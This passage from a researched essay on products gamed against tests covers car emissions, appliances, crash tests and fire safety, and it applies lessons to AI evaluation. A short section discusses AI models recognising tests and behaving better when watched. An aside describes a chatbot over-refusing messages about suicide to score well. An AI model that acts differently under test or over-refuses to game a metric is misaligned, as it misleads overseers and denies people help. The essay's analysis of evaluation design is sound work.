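The EU also dealt with the allowances in a 2018 regulation, which accepts that a test needs some tolerance but states that manufacturers should not exploit it, and introduces a method for correcting the results (EU, 2018). TNO (2015) had already worked out such corrections for deviations from the target speed, for the battery's state of charge and for the car's temperature. For example, if the battery is emptier at the end of the test than at the start, the calculation can add the fuel needed to recharge it. Charging the battery before the test then no longer improves the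 score, so nobody has to prove why a manufacturer did it.

The ICCT (2015) predicted that the new procedure would roughly halve the gap but might contain loopholes that would let it grow again. Both predictions have held up fairly well. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the peak under the old test at around 37%, for cars registered in 2016. For combustion cars registered from 2021 to 2023, including ordinary hybrids, drivers' records on Spritmonitor.de show a gap of 11% to 12%. Fuel monitors in the cars show 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. The monitors probably give the better average because they also cover company cars, which people tend to drive faster and with less concern for fuel costs.

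Combustion cars have become only slightly cleaner, even though their official emissions figures are more accurate. Between 2018 and 2023, official average emissions of new cars fell by 28%, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Nearly all of the real reduction came from people buying fully electric cars. Excluding those cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the real one by only 1%.

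The EU added a test of nitrogen oxide emissions on public roads and made it mandatory for most new cars in September 2019. An instrument at the exhaust measures emissions while the car drives in towns, in the countryside and on motorways. The driver has to steer and the traffic differs each time, so software cannot recognise the test by a fixed sequence of speeds or a motionless steering wheel. Diesels approved under this test have generally emitted far less nitrogen oxide in traffic than older ones.

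A road test counts only if the temperature, altitude and driving style fall within set ranges, so a manufacturer can still concentrate on controlling emissions within those ranges. The first version of the test allowed emissions up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable instruments are less precise.

### Fuel data from cars in use

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have needed a device that records their lifetime fuel consumption and distance travelled. Manufacturers collect the readings during servicing or wirelessly, and national authorities collect them at periodic inspections. The European Environment Agency's latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans. National authorities must also test cars already on the road to check their official CO2 values, as the European Commission explains in its first report on the data.

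A manufacturer cannot prepare a special car for this kind of measurement, and the car's software has no test to recognise. The drawback is that the data arrive slowly. When Díaz and colleagues did their analysis, they had data on 41% of the combustion cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023. A lab that replaces its AI model every few months could withdraw a model before such data revealed a problem.

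The monitors' most important finding concerns plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from a socket. Their official emissions depend on an assumption about how people use them. In simplified form, if $U$ is the share of distance driven on the battery, official emissions are

$$E = U \times E_{\text{battery}} + (1-U) \times E_{\text{engine}}.$$

Regulators call $U$, the share of kilometres driven on the battery, the utility factor. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 g/km on its engine. If the regulator assumes that people drive 84% of their kilometres on the battery, the official figure is 24 g/km. If they actually drive 28% on the battery, the car averages 108 g/km, even though it performs exactly as it did in the laboratory.

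The real share for cars from 2021 to 2023 was about 25% to 30%, according to Oeko-Institut's *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions of plug-in hybrid vehicles in real-world driving*, which uses data from around a million cars. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. For 2024, Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports average emissions of 145 g/km on the road, compared with 24 g/km officially. The road figure is only 14% lower than that of combustion cars. Transport & Environment campaigns for electric cars, but its figures come from the European Environment Agency's data on 220,000 vehicles.

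In 2025 the EU lowered the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on battery power, and it has scheduled another correction for 2027. *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* (Popa, 2026) reports that carmakers want the 2027 correction cancelled. The European Parliament was due to vote on the wider revision of the CO2 rules in November 2026.

Manufacturers responded to the first correction by giving their cars longer electric ranges. Transport & Environment's *Still smoking* calculates that for upgraded models, this offset three quarters of the increase in official emissions. The campaign group presents this as evidence that correcting the test leads to better cars, but that may be too optimistic, because a longer range earns a better official figure whether or not the owner charges the battery. The same report attributes the growing gap between official and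 real-world emissions partly to heavier, longer-range models whose electric motors are too weak. Fitting a bigger battery could now be the least a manufacturer has to do to comply, and it reduces emissions if drivers plug the car in but otherwise mostly adds weight.

### Appliances under slightly altered tests

The Volkswagen scandal made European researchers wonder whether makers of household appliances used similar tricks. EU law sets minimum energy efficiency requirements for many appliances and requires labels showing how efficient they are, while harmonised standards provide the test methods. From 2018 to 2021 the EU funded ANTICSS, a project in which 19 partners from eight countries, including test houses and market surveillance authorities, investigated the problem. Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021) is the project's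 final report.

The project defines circumvention as designing a product, or prescribing test instructions, so that the product behaves differently specifically in the test and gets a better result. This can happen in three ways: the product detects the test and automatically changes its behaviour, someone alters or presets the product for the test, or the product is programmed to change shortly after the customer starts using it.

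The project used the term "jeopardy effect" for cases where a product exploits a weakness in the rules without clearly breaking them. One example is an energy-saving function that works in the test but rarely at home. If a laboratory confirmed such an effect in a particular model, the project called that model "borderline to circumvention".

ANTICSS approached 278 experts and collected 39 suspected cases of circumvention. It followed up 18 of them by testing 24 models from eight product categories, chosen because they seemed likely to show it. The test houses first followed the harmonised standard, then repeated the test with a slight change to only the suspected condition, such as the load or the room temperature. If the result changed by more than the tolerance that authorities normally allow, and nobody could explain why, they treated the change as a sign of circumvention.

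One dishwasher clearly circumvented the test, and five other models were borderline. The project selected suspicious models, so these results do not show that a quarter of all appliances behave this way.

The dishwasher's manufacturer declared that it could hold 16 place settings. To fit them in, the test house had to follow instructions that customers never received, which included taking out a rack and splitting the cutlery basket in two. With everything left in place, the machine held only 12 and used 29% more energy and 34% more water per place setting.

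ANTICSS got stranger results from a washing machine. The standard requires tests at full and half load, which were 10 kg and 5 kg for this machine. ANTICSS also tested other loads on the same 60°C programme.

| Load | Energy used |
|---|---|
| 3 kg | 0.67 kWh |
| 4 kg | 0.63 kWh |
| 5 kg (standard half load) | 0.55 kWh |
| 6 kg | 0.95 kWh |
| 6.5 kg | 0.92 kWh |
| 8 kg | 0.88 kWh |
| 10 kg (standard full load) | 0.81 kWh |

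One washing machine used 17% more energy to wash 6 kg than to wash 10 kg. It might weigh the laundry and save energy only at exactly the two standard loads, which would be circumvention. Or it might run most efficiently around those loads, in which case customers who wash similar amounts would benefit too. The measurements could not show which explanation was right, so ANTICSS classed the machine as borderline.

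An oven manual contained a yoghurt recipe that told the cook to remove the shelf supports. Under the standard, testers must take out any part that the manual describes as not essential, so they measured the oven's volume without the supports and got 71 litres instead of 62. The energy efficiency index depends on volume, so the recipe improved the index by about 5% without changing the oven's energy use.

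Another oven had an economy mode that let the temperature fall from 190°C to 89°C during the energy measurement, which uses a wet brick in place of beef. The temperature recovered after testers opened the door to remove the brick. Using leftover heat can be a sensible way to save energy, and the brick still warmed as much as the standard required. But someone who sets an oven to 190°C would not expect it to spend much of the hour far below that.

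The gaming changed neither the dishwasher's nor the first oven's energy class. Oeko-Institut estimates that the behaviours ANTICSS found could waste between 395 and 5,982 terajoules of primary energy a year, depending on how common they are. Even the higher figure, about 1.7 terawatt-hours, is small compared with the energy savings lost to ordinary rule-breaking, such as wrong energy classes and missing labels. The EU's auditors likened those lost savings to the electricity consumption of Sweden and Hungary combined. An authority with a limited budget could therefore reasonably spend most of it on ordinary checks.

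Authorities cannot use the altered tests as proof that a product breaks the rules, because ANTICSS did not establish that other laboratories would get the same results. The project calls for the law to specify when altered tests can count as evidence.

### What the bans forbid

Since 2019, the EU's ecodesign regulations for particular products have banned products "designed to be able to detect they are being tested" that automatically change their performance "with the aim of reaching a more favourable level". This describes what Volkswagen did well, but it would not cover the dishwasher, the only clear case of circumvention that ANTICSS found, because the dishwasher did not detect the test. A tester removed the rack because the manufacturer's instructions required it. The EU's 2024 framework regulation on ecodesign is broader and also forbids instructions that alter a product specifically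 for testing.

The ban in EU vehicle law depends more on effects. It covers any part of a car's design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and uses them to make the emissions controls less effective in normal use. A regulator does not have to show that the car recognised a test. The law allows exceptions, such as protecting the engine from damage, and manufacturers have used them to defend systems that reduce exhaust cleaning in cool weather.

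### Applying this to AI

The ban on special test instructions would be fairly easy to apply to AI. A provider might ask a test house to use settings or hidden instructions that customers never get, which would be much like removing the dishwasher's rack. Such a request leaves a written record of who made it, so an authority can ask for the reason.

A ban on detecting tests would be much harder to enforce for AI models than for cars. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's software, so investigators could look for the code and the people who ordered it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its provider could truthfully deny having aimed for this. Banning the ability itself would also make little sense, because any model that reads well enough may notice that a scenario looks artificial.

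The vehicle law's focus on effects fits AI better, although it still applies only if a part of the design causes the problem. In a neural network, the cause may be spread over billions of parameters. An authority could instead compare results, as the West Virginia researchers and ANTICSS did. A tester could give a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and check whether it behaves worse without them. The provider would have to fix any large difference, whatever its cause.

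This comparison is less reliable for AI than for cars or washing machines. A washing machine cannot detect that an unusual 6 kg load is part of a test, but an AI model may recognise the altered test as well as the original. If it behaves well in both, the tester will find no difference. Changing the wording may also change the task, just as a mountain road demands more of an engine than a laboratory test does, so some differences could have nothing to do with the model recognising the test.

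Measuring real use avoids both problems, but few AI harms are as easy to measure as exhaust gas. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions leaves a record in a log, so a provider could count these events in real use and compare them with the test results. But a provider cannot tell from a CV sorter's log which rejections were wrong, and conversations with chatbots are far more private than a car's fuel consumption.

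Judging by the plug-in hybrid data, a more practical use for monitoring may be to check what providers assume about their users. For example, the risk estimate for a fracture detector depends on how many of the software's misses radiologists also overlook. Hospitals could measure this by comparing a sample of scans with later diagnoses.

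## Crash tests: real protection, first where the test looked

Changes that carmakers made for crash tests have saved lives, whereas much of what they did for the old fuel test improved little besides the official figure. The best-documented example comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit that has rated new cars since 1995. It is funded by car insurers, who pay when people get hurt, so it has little reason to be lenient. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, the institute buys the cars it crashes from dealers, which prevents manufacturers from supplying specially prepared ones.

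### A quarter of the car's front

In the institute's first frontal test, 40% of the car's width hits a deformable barrier at 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). By 2012 virtually every new car earned "good", the top grade, ahead of "acceptable", "marginal" and "poor". Yet people still died in frontal crashes in these cars. In about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured their drivers, only the outer edge of the front was hit, as when a car clips a tree.

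The small overlap test, introduced in 2012, imitates that crash. The driver's-side quarter of the car's front strikes a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, with a dummy the size of an average man at the wheel. Engineers grade the car on how far its structure intrudes into the cabin, what the dummy's sensors record, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

Cars that did well in the 40% test failed this one because their crush zones, which absorb energy by folding up, lie mostly in the middle half of the front. The barrier misses them, so the force goes into the front wheel and suspension and often drives the wheel back into the footwell. The driver moves sideways as well as forward, which some belts and airbags could not handle.

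Claims Journal (2012) reported that only three of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, earned a good or acceptable rating. The Mercedes C-Class and Audi A4 were rated poor. The Volvo S60 was rated good, and Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL Volvo S60 draw top ratings in new IIHS frontal crash* notes that Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s. Other companies could therefore have found the weakness too, but looking for it would not have earned them a better rating.

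Car makers then responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes three kinds of change. Makers reinforced the cabin, added energy-absorbing structures around the wing, or added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways past it. In eight models compared before and after a redesign, intrusion fell by between 6 and 45 cm. Three of these redesigns would have earned a better grade on intrusion alone but raised the risk of injury, because the new structure changed how the car and driver moved and the maker had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough.

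### The passenger side

For four years, IIHS published small overlap ratings only for the driver's side, because a car always has a driver but often has no front passenger. Then it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned a good rating on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings they would have received for the passenger side.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Structure compared with the driver's side |
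|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 25 cm more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 33 cm more intrusion |

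The pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off completely, and the RAV4's door came open, so a passenger could have been thrown out. On both cars, the difference between the two sides was visible with the bumper covers off. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, so an inspector with a checklist of design features would have passed both, but their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side only.

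Some of the smaller differences may be chance, and no car is perfectly symmetrical, because the parts that hold the pedals and steering wheel also brace the driver's footwell. But neither chance nor asymmetry easily explains why the CR-V and the RAV4 both did well when IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger side. Carmakers sell many models worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the right-hand side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, normally on the driver's side alone, and the RAV4 did not protect its passenger in that crash.

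Reinforcing only the driver's side was the least a maker could do to pass the test, but unlike a filter tuned to published attacks, it gave real protection to the person most often in the car. If a front passenger is present on one trip in four, strengthening the driver's side protects four times as many people as strengthening the passenger side. David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said it had even encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner. That order was sensible, but some makers did not go on to reinforce the passenger side, and more than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

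Ford strengthened the driver's side of its Escape for the 2017 model year and left the passenger side unchanged. IIHS's *Small overlap front* reports that the upper hinge pillar moved 12 cm into the cabin on the driver's side and 27 cm on the passenger side. From the dummies' readings, the institute estimated the risk of a knee, thigh or hip injury at 0% for the driver and 100% for the passenger's right leg.

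IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its highest award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings in new passenger-side* (2017) reports the first round, in which no car's structure was rated marginal or poor. The main problem was now airbags that let the passenger's head slide off. These were different models from the SUVs, so comparing the two rounds doesn't measure improvement directly. Still, IIHS engineer Becky Mueller thought that some makers had acted on the 2016 warning. Other makers took longer. The Escape's passenger side stayed the same through the 2019 models, and AutoTrader.ca's *IIHS rates pickup trucks in passenger side small overlap crashes* (2019) describes a Toyota Tundra with 38 cm of intrusion. By 2023 almost every vehicle tested earned a good rating on both sides.

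The passenger side was an easy gap to think of because it mirrors the side IIHS already tested. The untested conditions for an AI model, such as a less common language or a request spread over twenty messages, are much harder to list.

### Driver deaths by rating

Cars improved in the test, and better grades went with lower driver death rates in real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares the grades using frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020. The researchers divided the number of drivers killed by the number involved in police-reported frontal crashes, then adjusted for the vehicle's type and weight and the driver's age and sex. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die. The reduction was 11% for acceptable-rated vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% difference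 could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the measured benefit therefore comes from reaching an "acceptable" rating. The institute's awards require a "good" rating, but the study can't show whether improving from "acceptable" to "good" saves any lives.

The 12% probably understates the effect in small overlap crashes, the kind the test imitates, because the federal databases don't identify them and the study had to include all frontal crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of frontal-crash deaths in poor-rated cars, and the stronger structure helped only in those crashes, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48% reduction in small overlap deaths. The real figure is probably lower, since a stronger cabin should help in other crashes too.

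Differences between drivers could push the estimate the other way. Someone who looks up safety ratings before buying a car may also drive more slowly and always wear a seat belt, and adjusting for age and sex does not remove this difference. Counting deaths per crash accounts for careful drivers crashing less often, but not for their crashing at lower speeds. Good-rated cars also tend to be newer and may be safer in other ways. IIHS was also evaluating its own programme.

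Older tests show larger differences. Drivers of cars rated good in the original 40% test are 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle than drivers of cars rated poor. In the original side test, drivers of cars rated good are 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. These percentages cover only the kind of crash each test imitates, so they are not comparable with the 12%. An earlier study of the 40% test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found a clear trend toward fewer deaths in better-rated vehicles, but not in every vehicle group.

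IIHS (2026) estimated that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The calculation compares actual deaths with those that would have occurred if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen. It therefore credits the tests with every improvement, including those Volvo would have made anyway and those required by a stricter federal rule on roof strength. But if even half of the improvement was due to the ratings, they saved about 24,000 lives.

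### A legal minimum and a rating that moves

IIHS's tests can be demanding partly because IIHS can't take a car off the market. When it introduced the small overlap test, only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor. A regulator could hardly have banned the other 90%. A legal minimum has to be achievable for most of the industry by the deadline, while a published rating can start at a level that most products fail. But a rating has little influence on a manufacturer whose customers don't care about it, so the legal minimum is still necessary.

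The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has published crash ratings since 1997. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, its rating scale adopted limits developed for legislation, which provided only basic protection, and added stricter ones. For a dummy the size of an average man, the less strict limit was 50 mm of chest compression, which corresponds to a 50% risk of serious injury, and the stricter limit was 22 mm, which corresponds to a 5% risk.

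Suppose points rise evenly from none at 50 mm of compression to full marks at 22 mm. A carmaker that reduces compression from 49 mm to 36 mm goes from almost no points to half of them. Under a single pass mark of 50 mm, the car would have passed both before and after the change, so the money spent on it would not have improved the test result.

Euro NCAP lowered the 50 mm limit to 42 mm in 2015, and the 2026 rules for this dummy give full marks only at 20 mm. On the new scale, the car with 36 mm gets 27% of the points, and its maker would have to reach 31 mm to get back to half of them. AILuminate's relative grades for chatbots can have a similar effect.

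Without such revisions, a graded rating eventually stops rewarding improvement too. Once every car was rated good in the original 40% test, carmakers gained nothing by doing better in it. The test also didn't measure protection in the back seat, since its only dummy sat in the driver's seat. Carmakers put better belts in the front and often left the back unchanged. FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners* reports that in newer vehicles, belted adults face a higher risk of fatal injury in the rear than in the front.

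IIHS added a smaller dummy behind the driver in 2022. The Hyundai Sonata protected its driver well but got the lowest rating in 2023 entirely because of the back seat, and Hyundai then improved the rear restraints, according to NPR's *Back seats aren't as safe as they should be*. The number of award winners fell from 71 in 2024 to 48 at a similar point in 2025. The cars that dropped off the list had not become less safe (Consumer Reports, 2025). By March 2026, the number of winners had risen to 63, even though IIHS had tightened the rules again (IIHS, 2026).

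Euro NCAP now revises its tests every three years. The 2026 revision, the largest since 2009 according to Euro NCAP (2025), scores a car separately on four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. The lowest score determines the star rating, so a carmaker can't offset a weak cabin with excellent rescue information, though it may move a limited number of points between some neighbouring stages.

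Even so, nine of the ten cars in the November 2026 results earned five stars (Hesse, 2026, *Euro NCAP 2026*). Euro NCAP published its plans in 2022, so manufacturers may have used the time to prepare. The top grade could also already be too easy to earn. The percentage scores still distinguish the cars, but most buyers probably look at the star rating.

### A dummy the size of an average man

The driver-side and passenger-side small overlap tests both use dummies the size of an average man. Ellway and colleagues write that manufacturers design belts and airbags mainly for a mid-sized man, which they say is the only size the law requires. Women are 20–28% more likely than men to die in a given crash and 37–73% more likely to be seriously injured, after adjustment for speed and other factors, according to ETSC's *US study says vehicle choice and crash differences help explain greater injury*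 (2021).

Much of that gap has little to do with dummies. IIHS's *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021) reports that when researchers compared men and women in similar crashes, a large part of women's extra risk came from the vehicles and the crashes themselves. Women more often drive smaller cars and are more often in the car that another vehicle hits. World Highways' *Crash injury risks vary between males and females* adds that better crash protection had helped women more than men in most respects. Automotive Fleet cites a federal study that found a much smaller gap in newer vehicles than in older ones.

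This is good evidence that tests with a male dummy also protected women. A female dummy might still have helped, and the IIHS researchers found that women were still substantially more likely to injure their legs. The institute's frontal ratings also don't reflect the disadvantage of a small car. Each car hits the barrier with its own weight, so a heavier car faces a harder test. A small car and a large one can both be rated good, even though the large one usually protects its driver better.

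A smaller dummy solves only part of the problem. Euro NCAP first set the stricter chest limit for its small female dummy by scaling the male dummy's limit from 22 mm down to 18 mm, but in Consumer Reports' *Crash test bias*, injury researcher Kristy Arbogast objects that women are "not just smaller versions of males". IIHS's *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* argues for using other tools as well, because no set of physical dummies can represent every person's body.

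Any dummy also has quirks that engineers design for. In the dummy Euro NCAP uses for side impacts, a slight change in the arm's position can double the compression of the top rib from 20 to 40 mm, raising the estimated risk of injury from 0% to 50%. Manufacturers have responded with designs that lift the dummy's arm clear of the rib. Euro NCAP now accepts an alternative assessment of that rib under certain conditions, including evidence from computer models of the human body that the arm's position poses no extra risk to a person.

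Simulation also lets Euro NCAP test more body sizes and speeds than it could afford to with physical crashes. The manufacturer runs the simulations, so it could make its own car look safer than it is. For side impacts that throw the driver toward the middle of the car, Euro NCAP therefore picks cases at random from the submitted results and checks them against physical tests.

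## Fire tests: a chemical fix for furniture and a rigged sample for cladding

The cheapest way to pass a crash test usually protected somebody, if only the driver. A Californian fire test for furniture had a worse result. For almost 40 years, it led manufacturers to treat sofas with chemicals that probably did little against fires and ended up in people's blood.

### Twelve seconds of flame

The polyurethane foam in upholstered furniture burns fast. Fires involving such furniture cause about a quarter of the deaths in American house fires, according to *Factors for Consideration in an Open-Flame Test for Assessing Fire Blocking Performance*. In 1972, California ordered one of its agencies to write a flammability standard, and Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117) followed in 1975 (Chemical Insights, 2022).

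A tester held a candle-sized flame to a piece of bare foam for 12 seconds and then took the flame away. According to a later printing, the Bureau of Home Furnishings and Thermal Insulation's *Technical Bulletin 117* (2000), the foam passed if, on average, it charred no more than 6 inches (15 cm) and kept burning for no more than five seconds.

The foam also had to pass a cigarette test. An older study from the state agency, now the Bureau of Household Goods and Services, describes how a tester left a lit cigarette in the crevice of a small mock-up seat with a standard cotton velvet cover. To pass, the foam could lose no more than 20% of its weight.

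In a living room, a flame normally reaches the fabric cover first. Once the fabric is burning, the foam underneath is exposed to a fire much larger than a candle flame, for much longer than 12 seconds. TB 117 had separate requirements for fabrics, but it never tested the foam under the fabric that the customer would buy.

### Why chemicals were the cheapest fix

A manufacturer could have put a fire-resistant barrier between the cover and the foam, which can keep flames away from the foam in a real fire. But the flame test used bare foam, so neither a barrier nor a safer fabric helped the foam pass. The foam itself had to be harder to light, and manufacturers could do this by mixing in a flame retardant, without changing the sofa's design.

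*Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* explains that many companies then sold the treated furniture throughout the United States because a separate production line for California would have cost more. California's test therefore determined what went into many sofas sold in other states.

Britain has had stricter rules since 1988, and most manufacturers there also meet them with flame retardants. The rules require fabric and filling to resist ignition sources up to the equivalent of four burning sheets of newspaper. The treated upholstery is harder to ignite, so flame retardants can work in a large enough dose. *Reconciling chemical flame retardant exposure and fire risk in domestic furniture* points out that the chemicals cost much more than the material they protect, so manufacturers are unlikely to add more than they need to pass. In California, they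 only needed to add enough for the furniture to withstand a small flame for 12 seconds.

### From the sofa to the dust

The main flame retardant was pentaBDE, a mixture of bromine compounds called PBDEs. The United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mostly in furniture, according to *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*. In one old couch, it still made up about 4% of the foam's weight after more than two decades.

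PentaBDE does not bond chemically to the foam, so it escapes and settles in dust. Household dust accounts for an average of 82% of American adults' exposure to PBDEs, according to *Micro-extraction method for the analysis of flame retardants in dust*. Young children probably take in more, because they play on the floor and put their hands in their mouths.

*A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children* reports that dust in Californian homes contained 7 to 10 times as much pentaBDE as dust elsewhere in the United States and Canada. This is good evidence that TB 117 was responsible, since a general rise in the use of plastics would have affected other places too. Levels in Americans' bodies were up to ten times those in Europeans' bodies.

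Laboratory and animal studies have linked PBDEs to hormone disruption, reproductive problems and harm to the developing brain. Human evidence is harder to interpret, because people with more dust in their homes may differ in other ways. It was still strong enough for American industry to phase out pentaBDE voluntarily in 2004, and California also banned it.

The state kept the flame test, however, so manufacturers needed another chemical. Banning one chemical at a time was never likely to solve a problem that came from the test. *Monitoring Indoor Exposure to Organophosphate Flame Retardants* names TDCIPP, which also escapes into dust, as the most common flame retardant in foam from furniture bought after 2005. The market then moved toward other phosphorus compounds. Researchers still don't know their dangers well, but *Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant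 technologies* cites studies linking some of them to hormone effects, preterm birth and asthma.

In the earlier cost model, the company needed two units of the filter to pass, and each unit cut harm by 0.5. If each unit also added 2 to some harm that the test didn't measure, passing would raise total harm by 3. If the regulator then doubled the pass mark to make the product safer, the company would buy four units, and total harm would be 6 higher than with no filter.

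An AI test could have the same effect. If a chatbot scored points for refusing every message that mentioned suicide, the easiest way to score well would be a filter that also blocked messages from people asking for help.

### The chemical industry's case

Makers of flame retardants argued that treated products give people more time to escape. They cited a 1988 experiment at the US National Bureau of Standards in which treated products would have given people, on average, more than 15 times as long to get out of a room. But Vytenis Babrauskas, who led the experiment, objected that the treated products contained far more flame retardant than ordinary household furniture. The experiment showed that flame retardants can save lives, but it did not show that the amounts used to pass TB 117 did so.

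The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) later burned full-size chairs and found no practically significant benefit from the lightly treated foam. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* publicised these doubts and the health concerns in a series of investigative articles.

The industry's better argument was that some furniture fires do start with a candle, a lighter or a match. A standard without any flame test gives manufacturers no reason to protect against those fires. Chemtura, which made flame retardants, sued California in 2014 to keep an open-flame test, and lost.

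### A test that manufacturers could pass without chemicals

California's revised furniture standard took effect in January 2014. According to the Bureau of Household Goods and Services' *Technical Bulletin 117-2013* (2019), it is meant to reduce the danger of smouldering, the slow burning that a dropped cigarette can start. It has tests for cover fabrics, barriers, fillings and the material under the cushions.

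Manufacturers can now pass by choosing a fabric that resists smouldering, or by putting a barrier under one that doesn't. *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring* notes that the revision eliminated the need for flame retardants in upholstered furniture, although it did not ban them. CPSC's *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016) reviewed the case for using the standard nationally, and Congress adopted it nationally in a December 2020 law.

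In 2021, Kathryn Rodgers and colleagues reported that levels of several flame retardants in household dust fell after Californians replaced their old sofas or the foam inside them. People who keep an old sofa, or buy one second-hand, benefit much less, so a bad test can keep causing harm for decades after a regulator replaces it.

### A realistic test for cladding

TB 117 used real foam in unrealistic conditions. The British test for cladding, BS 8414, has much more realistic conditions. Builders put up a complete outer wall several metres high, with its panels, insulation and fire barriers. A technician then lights a large fire at the bottom to imitate flames from a window, and sensors measure how hot the wall gets higher up. A separate guide, BR 135, contains the pass criteria.

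Official guidance in England generally kept plastic insulation off buildings over 18 metres tall because it burns. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* explains that from 2005, the large-scale test gave manufacturers another way to sell it for those buildings. If a complete wall passed, builders could use it on a tall building, but the result covered only that combination of materials.

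On 14 June 2017, a fire spread up and around Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Grenfell Tower Inquiry, 2024), part of the public inquiry's final report, attributes the speed of the fire mainly to Arconic's aluminium panels on the tower's walls. The panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The insulation behind them also contributed. Most of it was Celotex RS5000, with a small amount of Kingspan K15.

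### Fireproof boards at the sensors

Celotex's first test wall failed in February 2014, when its outer panels distorted and pulled away. For the second attempt, the company used panels 12 mm thick instead of 8 mm. The wall would fail if its upper sensors got hotter than 600°C, and Celotex knew where those sensors would be. It added 6 mm boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn, at the upper sensors and at the top of the wall, and covered them with thinner panels to keep the surface nearly even.

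The new wall passed on 2 May 2014. Celotex then advertised RS5000, an existing product under a new name, as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m". Its brochures listed the parts of the tested wall but left out the magnesium oxide boards. The small print warned that the result applied only to the listed parts, but a builder who copied the list exactly would still have built a different wall from the one that passed.

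Celotex employees knew that the insulation was dangerous in many walls. In 2013, the employee running the project wrote that it shouldn't really go behind most cladding panels because "in the event of a fire it will burn". But he had also calculated that Celotex had missed out on selling 70,000 square metres of insulation in about six months because it had no product for tall buildings. Kingspan was already selling to that market, and Celotex copied wording from Kingspan's literature. As with carmakers' fuel tests, one company's gaming meant that its competitor would lose sales by being honest.

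Even if Celotex had run the test honestly, a pass would not have applied to Grenfell Tower, because the test wall had cement-based panels and the tower had aluminium panels with a plastic core.

### A pass for a product no longer on sale

In May 2005, a wall containing Kingspan's K15 passed the test with cement-based outer boards that nobody would install on a real building. The following year, Kingspan changed the chemistry of K15 and started using foil with small holes. The foil's manufacturer had warned that gases from the foam could escape through the holes and burn.

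Four walls with the new K15 failed fire tests in 2007 and 2008. The first test ended early because the laboratory was in danger of catching fire, and a Kingspan employee described it as a "raging inferno". In a smaller test, the new foam caught fire sooner than the old foam and gave off about twice as much heat. Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell the new foam.

In July 2014 another wall passed, this time with a trial version of K15 that Kingspan never sold. The Inquiry heard evidence that an employee had arranged to have the "trial" labels removed before the boards reached the test house. Kingspan used this result to sell ordinary K15 until October 2020.

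Fabricators could either rivet Arconic's cladding panels flat to a frame or fold them into box-like "cassettes" and hang them on rails. Arconic supported its application for a British certificate with fire test results for riveted panels only, but the panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes.

| Evidence | What the laboratory tested | What customers got |
|---|---|---|
| Celotex, May 2014 | A wall with fireproof boards at the upper sensors | A parts list without those boards |
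| Kingspan, May 2005 | The old K15 | From late 2006, a new K15 with different chemistry and foil |
| Kingspan, July 2014 | A trial version of K15 | Ordinary K15 |
| Arconic, for its 2008 certificate | Riveted panels | Riveted panels or cassettes |

Kingspan also claimed that K15 met "Class 0", a rating based on small-scale tests. It got the rating by testing only the foil, attached to a board that doesn't burn. Class 0 was also a poor guide to composite products, because a metal surface can hide a core that burns. A large-scale government test in 2001 gave striking results for aluminium panels with polyethylene cores. The government did not publish the results, and it left Class 0 in its guidance until after the Grenfell fire.

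### The test house and the certifiers

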